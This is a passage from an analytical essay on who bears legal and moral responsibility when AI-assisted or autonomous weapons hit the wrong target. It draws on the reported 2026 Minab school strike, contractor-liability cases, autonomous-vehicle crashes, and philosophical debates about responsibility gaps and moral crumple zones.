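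A state found responsible must stop the breach and make full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. Such a finding is hard to get. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and families generally cannot sue a foreign state in their own courts for what its forces did in war. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court. The two states settled in 1996, and no court ruled on who had done wrong. The United States paid the families of the 248 Iranians killed $61.8 million from public funds, without accepting legal liability.

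### Developers and contractors

A developer who takes no part in an attack could still be guilty of aiding a war crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a person who helps with a crime, including by "providing the means for its commission", but only if they do so for the purpose of facilitating it. A developer who sells targeting software for profit, and does not want it used to hit ambulances, does not have that purpose. Other international tribunals have required only that the helper knew the help would assist a crime.

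In 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. The court found that knowing the SS was using the gas to kill people was enough to convict the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, and sentenced both to death. It acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the supply. Targeting software differs because it has lawful uses, so a supplier can know that an army will use it to attack without knowing that the army will commit crimes.

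A developer also cannot be an accessory to a war crime if the officer's mistake means that no war crime occurred. A developer who secretly programmed the system to mark ambulances as guns might be guilty as the main offender, acting through an innocent officer. That would be sabotage, though, and the ordinary case involves a developer who tested the system inadequately.

Causation is also difficult to prove. Years may pass between a developer's design choice and the strike, and other people will have trained, configured and used the system in that time. Bo expects courts to ask what the developer could foresee. If nobody can explain why a trained model gave a particular output, it may be impossible to show that one developer's choice caused that output.

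Civil claims don't require proof of a guilty mind, but military contractors in the United States have strong defences. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

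In the ambulance case, this test would protect a company that disclosed its test results and built the confidence threshold the army had approved, but not one that hid the 20 per cent error rate. The test therefore moves the legal risk to whoever made the decision with full information. This is sensible, but the government made that decision and is usually immune.

The protection is broader in combat. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. American law preserves the government's immunity for combat activities in wartime, and the court held that contractors owe no duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force. Judges have since disagreed about how far this protection extends, especially where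 a contractor ignored its instructions. If an ambulance crew's families sued the company, they could expect it to cite *Koohi* first.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. More than 150 people died, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to Iranian officials cited in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg put the number of children at 123, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

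The school building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2017 a wall separated it from the rest of the compound, and satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. Amnesty International (2026) found people in front of the school in an image from December 2025.

Officers at US Central Command, which ran the strikes, created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report relayed by Middle East Eye. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

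Most of what is public about the Pentagon's own inquiry into the Minab school strike comes from anonymous officials, who told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed. Some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or conflicting intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and that nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site.

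In mid-October, officials said the inquiry into the Iran school strike had been all but complete for several months, but they planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

On 17 September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not verify it adequately. The mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school building and had "acted wilfully", in the sense of recklessly (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It rejected the idea that the missiles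 had missed a military target next door. The White House dismissed the findings. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose.

### What is not known about AI at Minab

"Over-reliance on AI" describes how staff behaved, but the software could have played any of several roles. Public accounts do not establish whether Maven nominated the school, moved it up a list, or only displayed a target that people had entered years before. They also do not show what the person who approved the strike saw, or for how long. Zee News found no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target by itself. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying weaknesses in the intelligence.

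For criminal law, the most important conflict between the accounts is over whether users were warned. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts telling users to re-verify old data, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes one source as saying "It was obviously old info". Officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead said that staff had relied on Maven to alert them, and it did not.

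Both accounts could be true, since they may concern different systems or different people, but their legal consequences differ greatly. A commander who read an alert about this building and dismissed it was aware of a risk, which is the core of recklessness. A planner who saw no alert and assumed that the software had checked was at most negligent. If the alerts covered hundreds of old records in general terms, a commander would have known that some targets were probably wrong but had no particular reason to doubt this one. This is the same problem as with the 20 nominations, but with more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

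### Which rule would reach which failure

| Reported failure at Minab | Rule most likely to reach it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 observations never reached the targeting database | State responsibility for inadequate verification | No court is likely to have jurisdiction |
| Commanders set aside alerts about old data | Criminal law, where recklessness is enough | Proof that a particular officer knew of the risk to this building |
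| Staff assumed that Maven would flag stale intelligence | Military discipline for neglect of duty | The assumption may have been normal practice |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | State responsibility | Cutting staff is not a war crime |
| Maven raised no alarm about the record | A civil claim, if the company had undertaken to provide that check | Contractor defences, and Palantir's denial that this was its job |

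The UN mission's conclusion is strongest as a finding about the state. The mission attributes recklessness to "the US", which may combine what an analyst noted in 2019 with what a commander ignored in 2026. A country cannot stand trial for a war crime, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a specific person was aware of the risk, and prove it beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the mission's "reasonable grounds to believe".

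The label "indiscriminate" is also open to question. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning in its title. An indiscriminate attack is usually one that the attackers do not or cannot direct at a specific military objective, but the mission found that the missiles were aimed at one building. A mistaken attack on a chosen building looks more like a failure to verify the target. In the mission's favour, attackers who make no serious effort to learn whether a building is a school are treating the difference between military and civilian as unimportant, and the ban on indiscriminate attacks exists to prevent that.

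The ICC is unlikely to settle the question. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, and the United States can veto a Security Council referral. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but that would expose its own officials to prosecution, and the same UN report accuses them of crimes against humanity against protesters.

American military law could reach further than the Rome Statute if the authorities chose to use it, because it punishes neglect of duty and killing through culpable negligence without proof that anyone meant to hit civilians. They brought no criminal charges, however, over a 2015 attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members administratively and argued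 that "war crime" was a term for intentional acts.

### Dividing fault in civil courts

Civil courts regularly divide responsibility for an outcome between a person and a machine's maker, which criminal courts cannot do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 kilometres an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

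In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total against Tesla to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting the company in July, lists the case as pending.

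Responsibility can be divided very unevenly. In another fatal Florida crash, after an 18-year-old drove a Tesla at 116 miles an hour, the company bore 1 per cent, according to WLRN's *Appeals court says Tesla only 1% responsible in lawsuit* (2025). Juries reach these percentages by judging conduct and its consequences, not by applying a formula like those for measuring the human share of a decision. Another jury might have given Tesla 20 or 45 per cent on the same evidence.

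That imprecision is tolerable in a dispute about money. The court can't undo a loss of $129 million, and if nobody else pays, the victims bear all of it. The jury can also divide the loss in any proportion, and a rough share is usually fairer than making one party pay everything or nothing.

The $200 million in punitive damages was a punishment for Tesla's own conduct, so the jury did not divide it between McGee and Tesla. To award it, the jury had to find gross negligence, which the instructions quoted by Hanson Bridgett (2025) describe as a "conscious disregard or indifference" to the lives of others. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That alone does not rebut the case for punishment, since two parties can both behave appallingly. The foundation's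 other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, does address whether Tesla deserved punishment.

Criminal guilt, like a punitive award, is decided separately for each defendant. Each one either satisfies every element of the offence or does not, and one person's guilt does not reduce another's. If the officer and the commander both know that the vehicle is an ambulance and both sign the order, each is fully guilty. If neither knows, two findings of 50 per cent responsibility do not add up to a crime. A judge can sentence a minor participant more lightly, but only after a conviction. A verdict of "33 per cent guilty" would also be hard to reconcile with the rule that any reasonable doubt means acquittal.

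### The Uber test driver

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up too late.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking system. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors.

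Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

It was fair to examine Vasquez's conduct in a criminal case, since her job was to watch the road. But the criminal process examined only her, the person nearest to the impact, although investigators had also identified failures by others. Bo fears the same pattern in targeting. An officer who approves a strike without opening the video is easy to identify from the console log, while responsibility for the threshold, the quota and the missing data is spread across several offices.

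Dividing fault among those responsible would reflect what happened in the ambulance strike better than convicting the officer alone, but it would not guarantee the families much money. In Florida, each negligent defendant pays only its own share of the damages. Suppose a court applying the same rule valued the families' loss at $3 million and assigned 33 per cent of the fault to the software company and 67 per cent to the military. Because the military is immune, the families would receive only the company's share, about $1 million. If the company could rely on *Koohi*, they would receive nothing.

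## Moral responsibility and joint agency

"Responsible" can mean several things here. An officer is answerable for a strike if other people can fairly demand that the officer explain their part in it. The officer is blameworthy if that part was wrong and there is no good excuse for it. A person or an organisation owes repair if it ought to do something for the victims, such as paying them, apologising or fixing the fault. Blame is also separate from legal liability, since a court can make a company pay victims' families even if nobody there deserves blame, and may never hold a blameworthy person liable.

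People or states can owe an explanation or compensation for a harm without being to blame for it. Suppose a careful pilot hits an ambulance because of a defect that nobody could have discovered. The pilot should still explain the launch, and the state may still owe the families money, but the pilot is not to blame. The philosophical argument about autonomous weapons is mostly about blame. Its central claim is that such weapons create a responsibility gap, in which a harm calls for blame but nobody meets the conditions for being blamed.

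### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem and illustrated it with a vehicle on Mars. In one version, a technician on Earth steers the vehicle by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician had too little control to be responsible, so society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost. In another version, the vehicle steers itself and learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator can't be said to have steered it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars.

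Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should stand trial. He and Matthias argue along much the same lines:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine makes a choice, its operator and programmers neither control that choice nor foresee it.
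3. They therefore do not deserve blame for the harm that follows.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
5. There is no other candidate, so nobody deserves blame.

Matthias bases the second premise on how such machines learn. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so engineers can test its behaviour but cannot inspect the weights and list what the network has learned or missed. If it learns by trial and error while in use, some errors are unavoidable. Sparrow adds that a manufacturer who discloses that a weapon may attack the wrong target passes responsibility to whoever uses it anyway. But he thinks the commander's responsibility weakens as the weapon becomes more autonomous, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does.

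Sparrow supports the fourth premise by arguing that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. An army could destroy a guilty robot, but this would not punish it unless the robot could suffer in a way that people took seriously.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. In his view, respect for an enemy requires that somebody can be responsible for killing him, and his relatives have a right to know who killed him and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to a weapon that typically does so.

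### What the pilot's share changes

The second premise changes when a person keeps part of the choice. The pilot in the running example controls which vehicles the weapon can reach, what type it looks for and when it arrives, but not which of the eight vehicles it hits. The pilot cannot foresee the particular mistake, but one who knows that the weapon wrongly accepts one lorry or ambulance in five can foresee a risk of about 9 per cent that it will hit one of the three such vehicles in the area.

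Whether the pilot can be blameworthy then depends on what kind of control the first premise requires. If it requires control over the exact object hit, the pilot escapes blame, but so does a gunner who knowingly fires inaccurate shells close to a playground, because the gunner cannot control or foresee where any one shell will land. Hardly anyone would excuse the gunner on that ground. If the premise requires only control over the risk, the pilot may deserve blame for launching at 9 per cent.

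Sparrow anticipates the comparison with artillery and accepts it for existing weapons. He thinks the comparison will fail for more autonomous weapons because they will really choose their targets, which is different from being inaccurate. His argument therefore needs the extra premise that the machine's choice breaks the connection between the harm and the people who sent the machine. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that unpredictability alone does not break this connection. Somebody who uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the harm it does.

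The extra premise is doubtful. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. But parents stop being responsible for grown children partly because the children can be held responsible themselves, and Sparrow denies that the machine can be. He draws a closer comparison with child soldiers, who make real choices without fully understanding them, and says that nobody is responsible when they kill civilians. But if a commander arms a ten-year-old, most people would surely blame the commander more because the child cannot bear the blame. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) rejects the premise altogether, on the grounds that machines only execute processes and do not choose anything.

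Nobody is to blame for some harms still, such as the one caused by the undiscoverable defect. But these harms may not form a responsibility gap, because a harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented calls for grief and perhaps compensation, but not obviously for blame. Matthias treats the sandstorm this way. His learning vehicle seems different mainly because somebody decided to send a machine whose mistakes they could not predict, and that person can answer for the decision.

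Matthias's argument also depends on machines that keep learning after delivery. If engineers freeze a weapon's software before launch, every copy has the same weaknesses. The first strike on an ambulance may be an accident, but anyone who reads the report on that strike and then launches another copy near an ambulance can foresee the error. Experience can therefore close the responsibility gap if the armed force investigates the strike and tells the next pilot what it found.

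### Subordinate or instrument

Nyholm grants that a military robot acts in a limited sense. It pursues goals, follows rules and gives way to people who can stop it. It lacks what he calls responsible agency, which includes the ability to understand criticism and respond by defending or changing one's conduct. He concludes that the robot is a subordinate in a collaboration that people start and supervise. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but Nyholm holds the adult responsible because the adult began the robbery, is supervising it and would give orders if necessary.

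In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) objects that a person and a machine of this kind do not act together. Two friends on a walk each intend that they walk together and know that the other intends it, whereas strangers who happen to walk side by side have no such shared intention. A passenger in an automated car may intend to get home while the car has the goal of reaching an address. The car does its job well although neither intends a joint journey. Likewise, the pilot's weapon needs only to find a match for its profile.

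Köhler mostly agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible, but explains it more simply by saying that people use the machine as an instrument. Police use attack dogs this way, even though a dog, like the machine, acts partly on its own. Handlers must keep the dog from harming bystanders, and they are responsible for the harm if they took too great a risk. Trainers must prepare the dog properly and warn its users of the dangers. Köhler thinks designers of AI have stricter duties than dog trainers because they control more of what they make.

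The difference matters when jamming cuts the pilot's link to the weapon, because the pilot can no longer supervise it. Nyholm can still point to a commander who will stop using the weapon if it performs badly, but that comes too late for this ambulance. On Köhler's account, the pilot is responsible for launching a weapon that might lose its link, much as a handler is responsible for letting an attack dog off the lead in a park. Köhler's account is better here, and Nyholm himself accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of machines they could not stop.

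### Answering for the risk

Köhler's account is close to a more general view that whoever knowingly imposes a risk is responsible for whatever follows. The main difficulty for this view is luck. If 100 pilots launch the same weapon with the same care, and each launch has a 9 per cent chance of hitting a protected vehicle, about nine will hit one. The others did the same thing, so it seems unfair to blame only those who hit a vehicle.

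Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin raised this problem about automated cars. As Nyholm reports, they proposed that all users should share responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance. This is a good way to pay for repair, but it does not settle who deserves blame. All 100 pilots, including those who hit guns, acted wrongly if the 9 per cent risk was unjustified, and none did if it was justified. The nine have more to explain, and the families of the people they hit have a claim to repair, but the nine are no more blameworthy than the rest.

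The word "knowingly" causes a further problem, because a pilot who has seen only a summary that understates the weapon's error rate does not knowingly impose the higher risk. To find someone who did, one has to look beyond the pilot to other people in the organisation.

### Many hands

Nyholm leaves open which of the people involved with a machine bears most responsibility, but suggests asking, among other things, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. For the pilot's weapon, the answers could be, respectively, the pilot, the commander, an analyst with a drone overhead, and the test engineer.

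In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. On this account, autonomous weapons raise an old problem of large organisations rather than a new kind of gap. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. According to Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Nissenbaum argued that the number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of key individuals.

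Targeting software can also spread people's contributions to a strike over years. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* cites the law professor Laurie Blank, who uses the term "temporal accountability collapse" for the difficulty of tracing a death back to classification errors that arose long before, while engineers were training the model. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, therefore wants accountability to begin with the choice of training data, the testing and the incentives that reward speed. She recommends that states document the decisions at each stage in a form that independent reviewers can trace.

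Better records help if somebody did wrong and the organisation's size conceals it, but they help less if every contribution was small. Suppose an engineer accepts a slightly loose threshold, an analyst uses day-old pictures, a planner draws the area a little too large, a technician skips a minor sensor check and the pilot accepts grainy video. If each choice independently adds a 2 per cent risk of hitting a protected vehicle, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). Each person might reasonably consider 2 per cent acceptable, though all of them would reject 9.6 per cent. A complete investigation would find five small compromises and perhaps nobody who deserves serious blame.

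This could happen with no machine involved, which supports the claim that the problem is old. It also shows that an old problem can leave a real gap in responsibility. Somebody should have added the risks together, and if nobody had that job, the fault lies in how the organisation divided its work.

### Blaming the institution

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. Köhler adopts their conditions for agency, which are that an agent represents the world, has goals, and acts to achieve those goals. These conditions are easy to meet, and Köhler thinks even a program that plays the board game Go meets them. List and Pettit hold that an agent can be blamed only if it also faces a choice that matters morally, is able to understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

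One argument for treating a group as more than its members depends partly on how groups combine opinions. Suppose three officers review a nominated vehicle, and a strike is allowed only if the vehicle is a gun and no civilians are near it.

| Officer | Is it a gun? | Is the area clear of civilians? | Should the strike go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
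| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If a form records only the majority's answers to the first two questions, both boxes are marked yes and the strike goes ahead, although two of the three officers think it should not. NATO leaves the decision to a commander rather than a vote, but a commander who sees only the two boxes would reach the same result. Each officer may have answered honestly and carefully. The fault lies in the procedure, which the institution can change.

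One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, whose managers had dismissed captains' requests for a light on the bridge showing whether the doors were shut. The manslaughter case against the company failed because the evidence was not strong enough to convict any senior manager. Pettit thinks a company like this can deserve blame that its individual members do not.

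This fits the reported failures at Minab quite well, because the analyst's observations about the school reportedly never reached the main targeting database. Unlike criminal law, a moral judgement about the institution can combine what several people knew.

An armed force cannot suffer as a person does, so if Sparrow is right that blame requires an ability to suffer, his reason for excusing the machine also excuses the institution. Nyholm's idea of responsible agency is a better guide. Unlike a loitering munition, an armed force can understand criticism and defend or change its procedures, because it has people who can do these things on its behalf.

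Blaming the institution may also let individuals avoid responsibility. List and Pettit accept that members can still deserve blame for what they contributed, so saying that the system failed does not excuse a manager who refused to pay for a warning light.

### The moral crumple zone

All these accounts concern who deserves blame, whereas Elish examines who actually gets it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

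Her main examples come from nuclear power and aviation. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of the level of cooling water. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Early headlines nevertheless attributed the accident to human error, meaning error by the operators.

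In 2009, the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze while the plane was crossing the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the crew misunderstood what was happening, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft's had not yet been replaced. Much of the news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish notes that American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft's operation, even though automation now does much of the flying.

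A responsibility gap and a crumple zone can occur in the same accident, because the public may blame the operator even when nobody deserves blame. Elish says that the crumple zone describes how operators may absorb responsibility when gaps in accountability occur, not why the gaps occur. The philosopher John Danaher describes a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody for a death but a machine is not a suitable target for punishment. This could lead them to blame the operator. Sparrow had also warned that insisting on blaming the commander would be unfair.

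In Elish's cases, though, other people were to blame. The managers at Three Mile Island could have shut down the reactor and fixed the fault. The crumple zone there arose from a problem of many hands, in which several people shared responsibility but the operators took the blame. If nobody deserves blame, the public should stop looking for a culprit and compensate the victims, but if others do, investigators should look beyond the operators.

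Elish does not think that every automated system has this effect. In the Therac-25 accidents, the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the public heard of the overdoses, months of inquiries had already blamed the manufacturer. Targeting is more like her other cases, because the officer's name is on the approval and the history of the threshold may be secret.

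Operators with limited control can still affect the outcome. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. An officer with a quota of 40 nominations an hour and no video may well be in a moral crumple zone. But an officer who had live video and ten free minutes, and checked neither the video nor the time available, is not in one merely because others also made mistakes.

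### The same ambulance, hit twice

A pair of strikes can test these accounts. In both, the pilot sees the same eight vehicles on grainy video. One is an ambulance, but a tree hides its red cross. In the first strike, the pilot mistakes the ambulance for a gun and marks it, and the weapon follows the mark. In the second, the pilot assigns only the area and the target profile, and the weapon selects the ambulance because the ambulance's tracked chassis resembles a gun's. The pilot takes equal care in both strikes, and the risk of hitting a protected vehicle is the same.

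| Account | The pilot marks the ambulance | The weapon selects the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | The pilot is to blame if careless | Possibly nobody is to blame |
| Supervised collaboration | The pilot is responsible | The people supervising the weapon are responsible |
| Many hands | The pilot and others who contributed | The same people, and more of the engineers |
| Group agency | The armed force may share the blame | The armed force may share the blame |
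| Knowingly imposed risk | The pilot answers for the risk taken | The pilot answers for the same risk |

The risk account deals best with the pilot's blame. If the video was the best available and the risk was acceptable, the pilot is not blameworthy in either case. If the pilot could have moved the drone to look behind the tree and did not bother, the pilot is blameworthy in both cases, including the one where the weapon made the mistake.

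The two cases differ in what the pilot can explain. A pilot who marked the ambulance can say why it looked like a gun, while one who assigned the area can explain only the choice of field, time and weapon. An engineer may be able to show that the chassis produced a high score, but that identifies a cause of the strike, not anyone's reason for choosing that vehicle. A family that asks why the weapon hit this vehicle and not the one beside it therefore gets a poorer answer in the second case. How much this matters is debatable, since learning that the pilot mistook the ambulance for a gun would also be little comfort.

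The engineers had no part in the pilot's misreading of the video, but they chose the pictures used to train the software to recognise guns. If those pictures included no tracked ambulances and the engineers knew that armies use them, the engineers may deserve blame for the weapon's error. That would not reduce the pilot's blame for failing to look, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided among people.

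### What people can share

After a mistaken strike, compensation is the easiest duty to share, because the victims' families can use the money whoever pays it. An apology is harder to delegate, because it means little from someone with no connection to the strike. A promise that the error will not recur is worth something only from people who can change the software or the procedures.

Several people can also be answerable for one strike, each for a different part. The pilot explains the choice of area, the engineer explains the threshold, and the commander explains why nobody passed on the test report. If nobody puts these explanations together, the families receive several partial accounts and no full account of the strike. An armed force can prevent this by making one officer responsible for the whole explanation.

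One person cannot take on another's blame. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who did this would be answerable for the strike and could commit the army to making amends, which would be better for the victims' families. But if the general had acted reasonably, accepting responsibility would not make the general blameworthy, just as an innocent man who confesses to protect his brother does not become guilty. The general would have volunteered to be a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. If the general accepted responsibility without asking how the weapon had performed in tests, that would be reckless, and the general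 would deserve blame for it.

Wood and Rebera claim that when a machine takes over a human role, people may redistribute responsibility but never eliminate it. This is plausible for answerability and repair, because an armed force can always assign somebody to explain a strike and pay compensation. The claim is too strong for blame, because nobody is to blame for an accident that nobody could have prevented.

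### The soldier who is washing

Suppose now that the weapon makes no mistake, and that the crew of one of the five guns are washing in a stream beside their gun. The law permits an attack on them because they are enemy soldiers who have neither surrendered nor been wounded, but some soldiers would still hold their fire.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who had an enemy in view and chose not to shoot. The writer Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War, looked through his telescopic sight and saw a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not fire at a man who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands.

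Philosophers call these "naked soldier" cases. Wood and Rebera use them to argue that software may correctly identify a lawful target and still miss a reason not to attack. They do not claim that killing the soldier would be wrong. Programmers could write a rule against attacking people who are bathing, but it would not cover the man with the trousers. Nobody can list in advance every detail that might make a soldier hesitate. Wood and Rebera think a trained person can notice such a detail without looking for it.

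A pilot who assigns the weapon an area and cannot watch its approach gives up the chance to notice the men in the stream. With live video and an abort button, the pilot keeps that chance until the link fails. Without them, the pilot can still show a more general kind of mercy, by leaving the stream out of the area or delaying the launch until after the hour when crews usually wash. But this is a policy towards soldiers the pilot has not seen, whereas Orwell responded to one man he could see.

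Artillery crews gave up the chance to show mercy long ago, since they usually fire at people they cannot see. A weapon that searches for its own targets therefore takes away very little opportunity for mercy when it replaces an artillery barrage, but more when it replaces a pilot watching through a camera. An officer who approves every strike but sees each target only as a dot on a map has also lost this chance.

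Mercy can also harm others. The spared crew may shell a town that evening, and its residents could reasonably complain that they suffered for the pilot's generosity. A person who can see the target may also act from hatred, which a weapon cannot feel. Graves's reluctance made no difference to the bather once somebody else had the rifle, which shows how fragile this kind of mercy is.

The soldiers have no right to be spared, so the pilot does not wrong them by failing to look for a reason to spare them, and is not to blame for their deaths. The pilot, or the commander who chose the weapon, is still answerable for arranging the attack so that nobody could hesitate. Wood and Rebera hold that a person must first use judgement in deciding whether to deploy the system at all. They also treat judgement as a resource that runs out under pressure. A commander facing a swarm of incoming drones may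 have good reason to hand some decisions to machines and save attention for others. But if a commander sends a searching weapon over the stream on a quiet afternoon, when a pilot and a working camera are available, the attack loses the chance of mercy with very little benefit in return.
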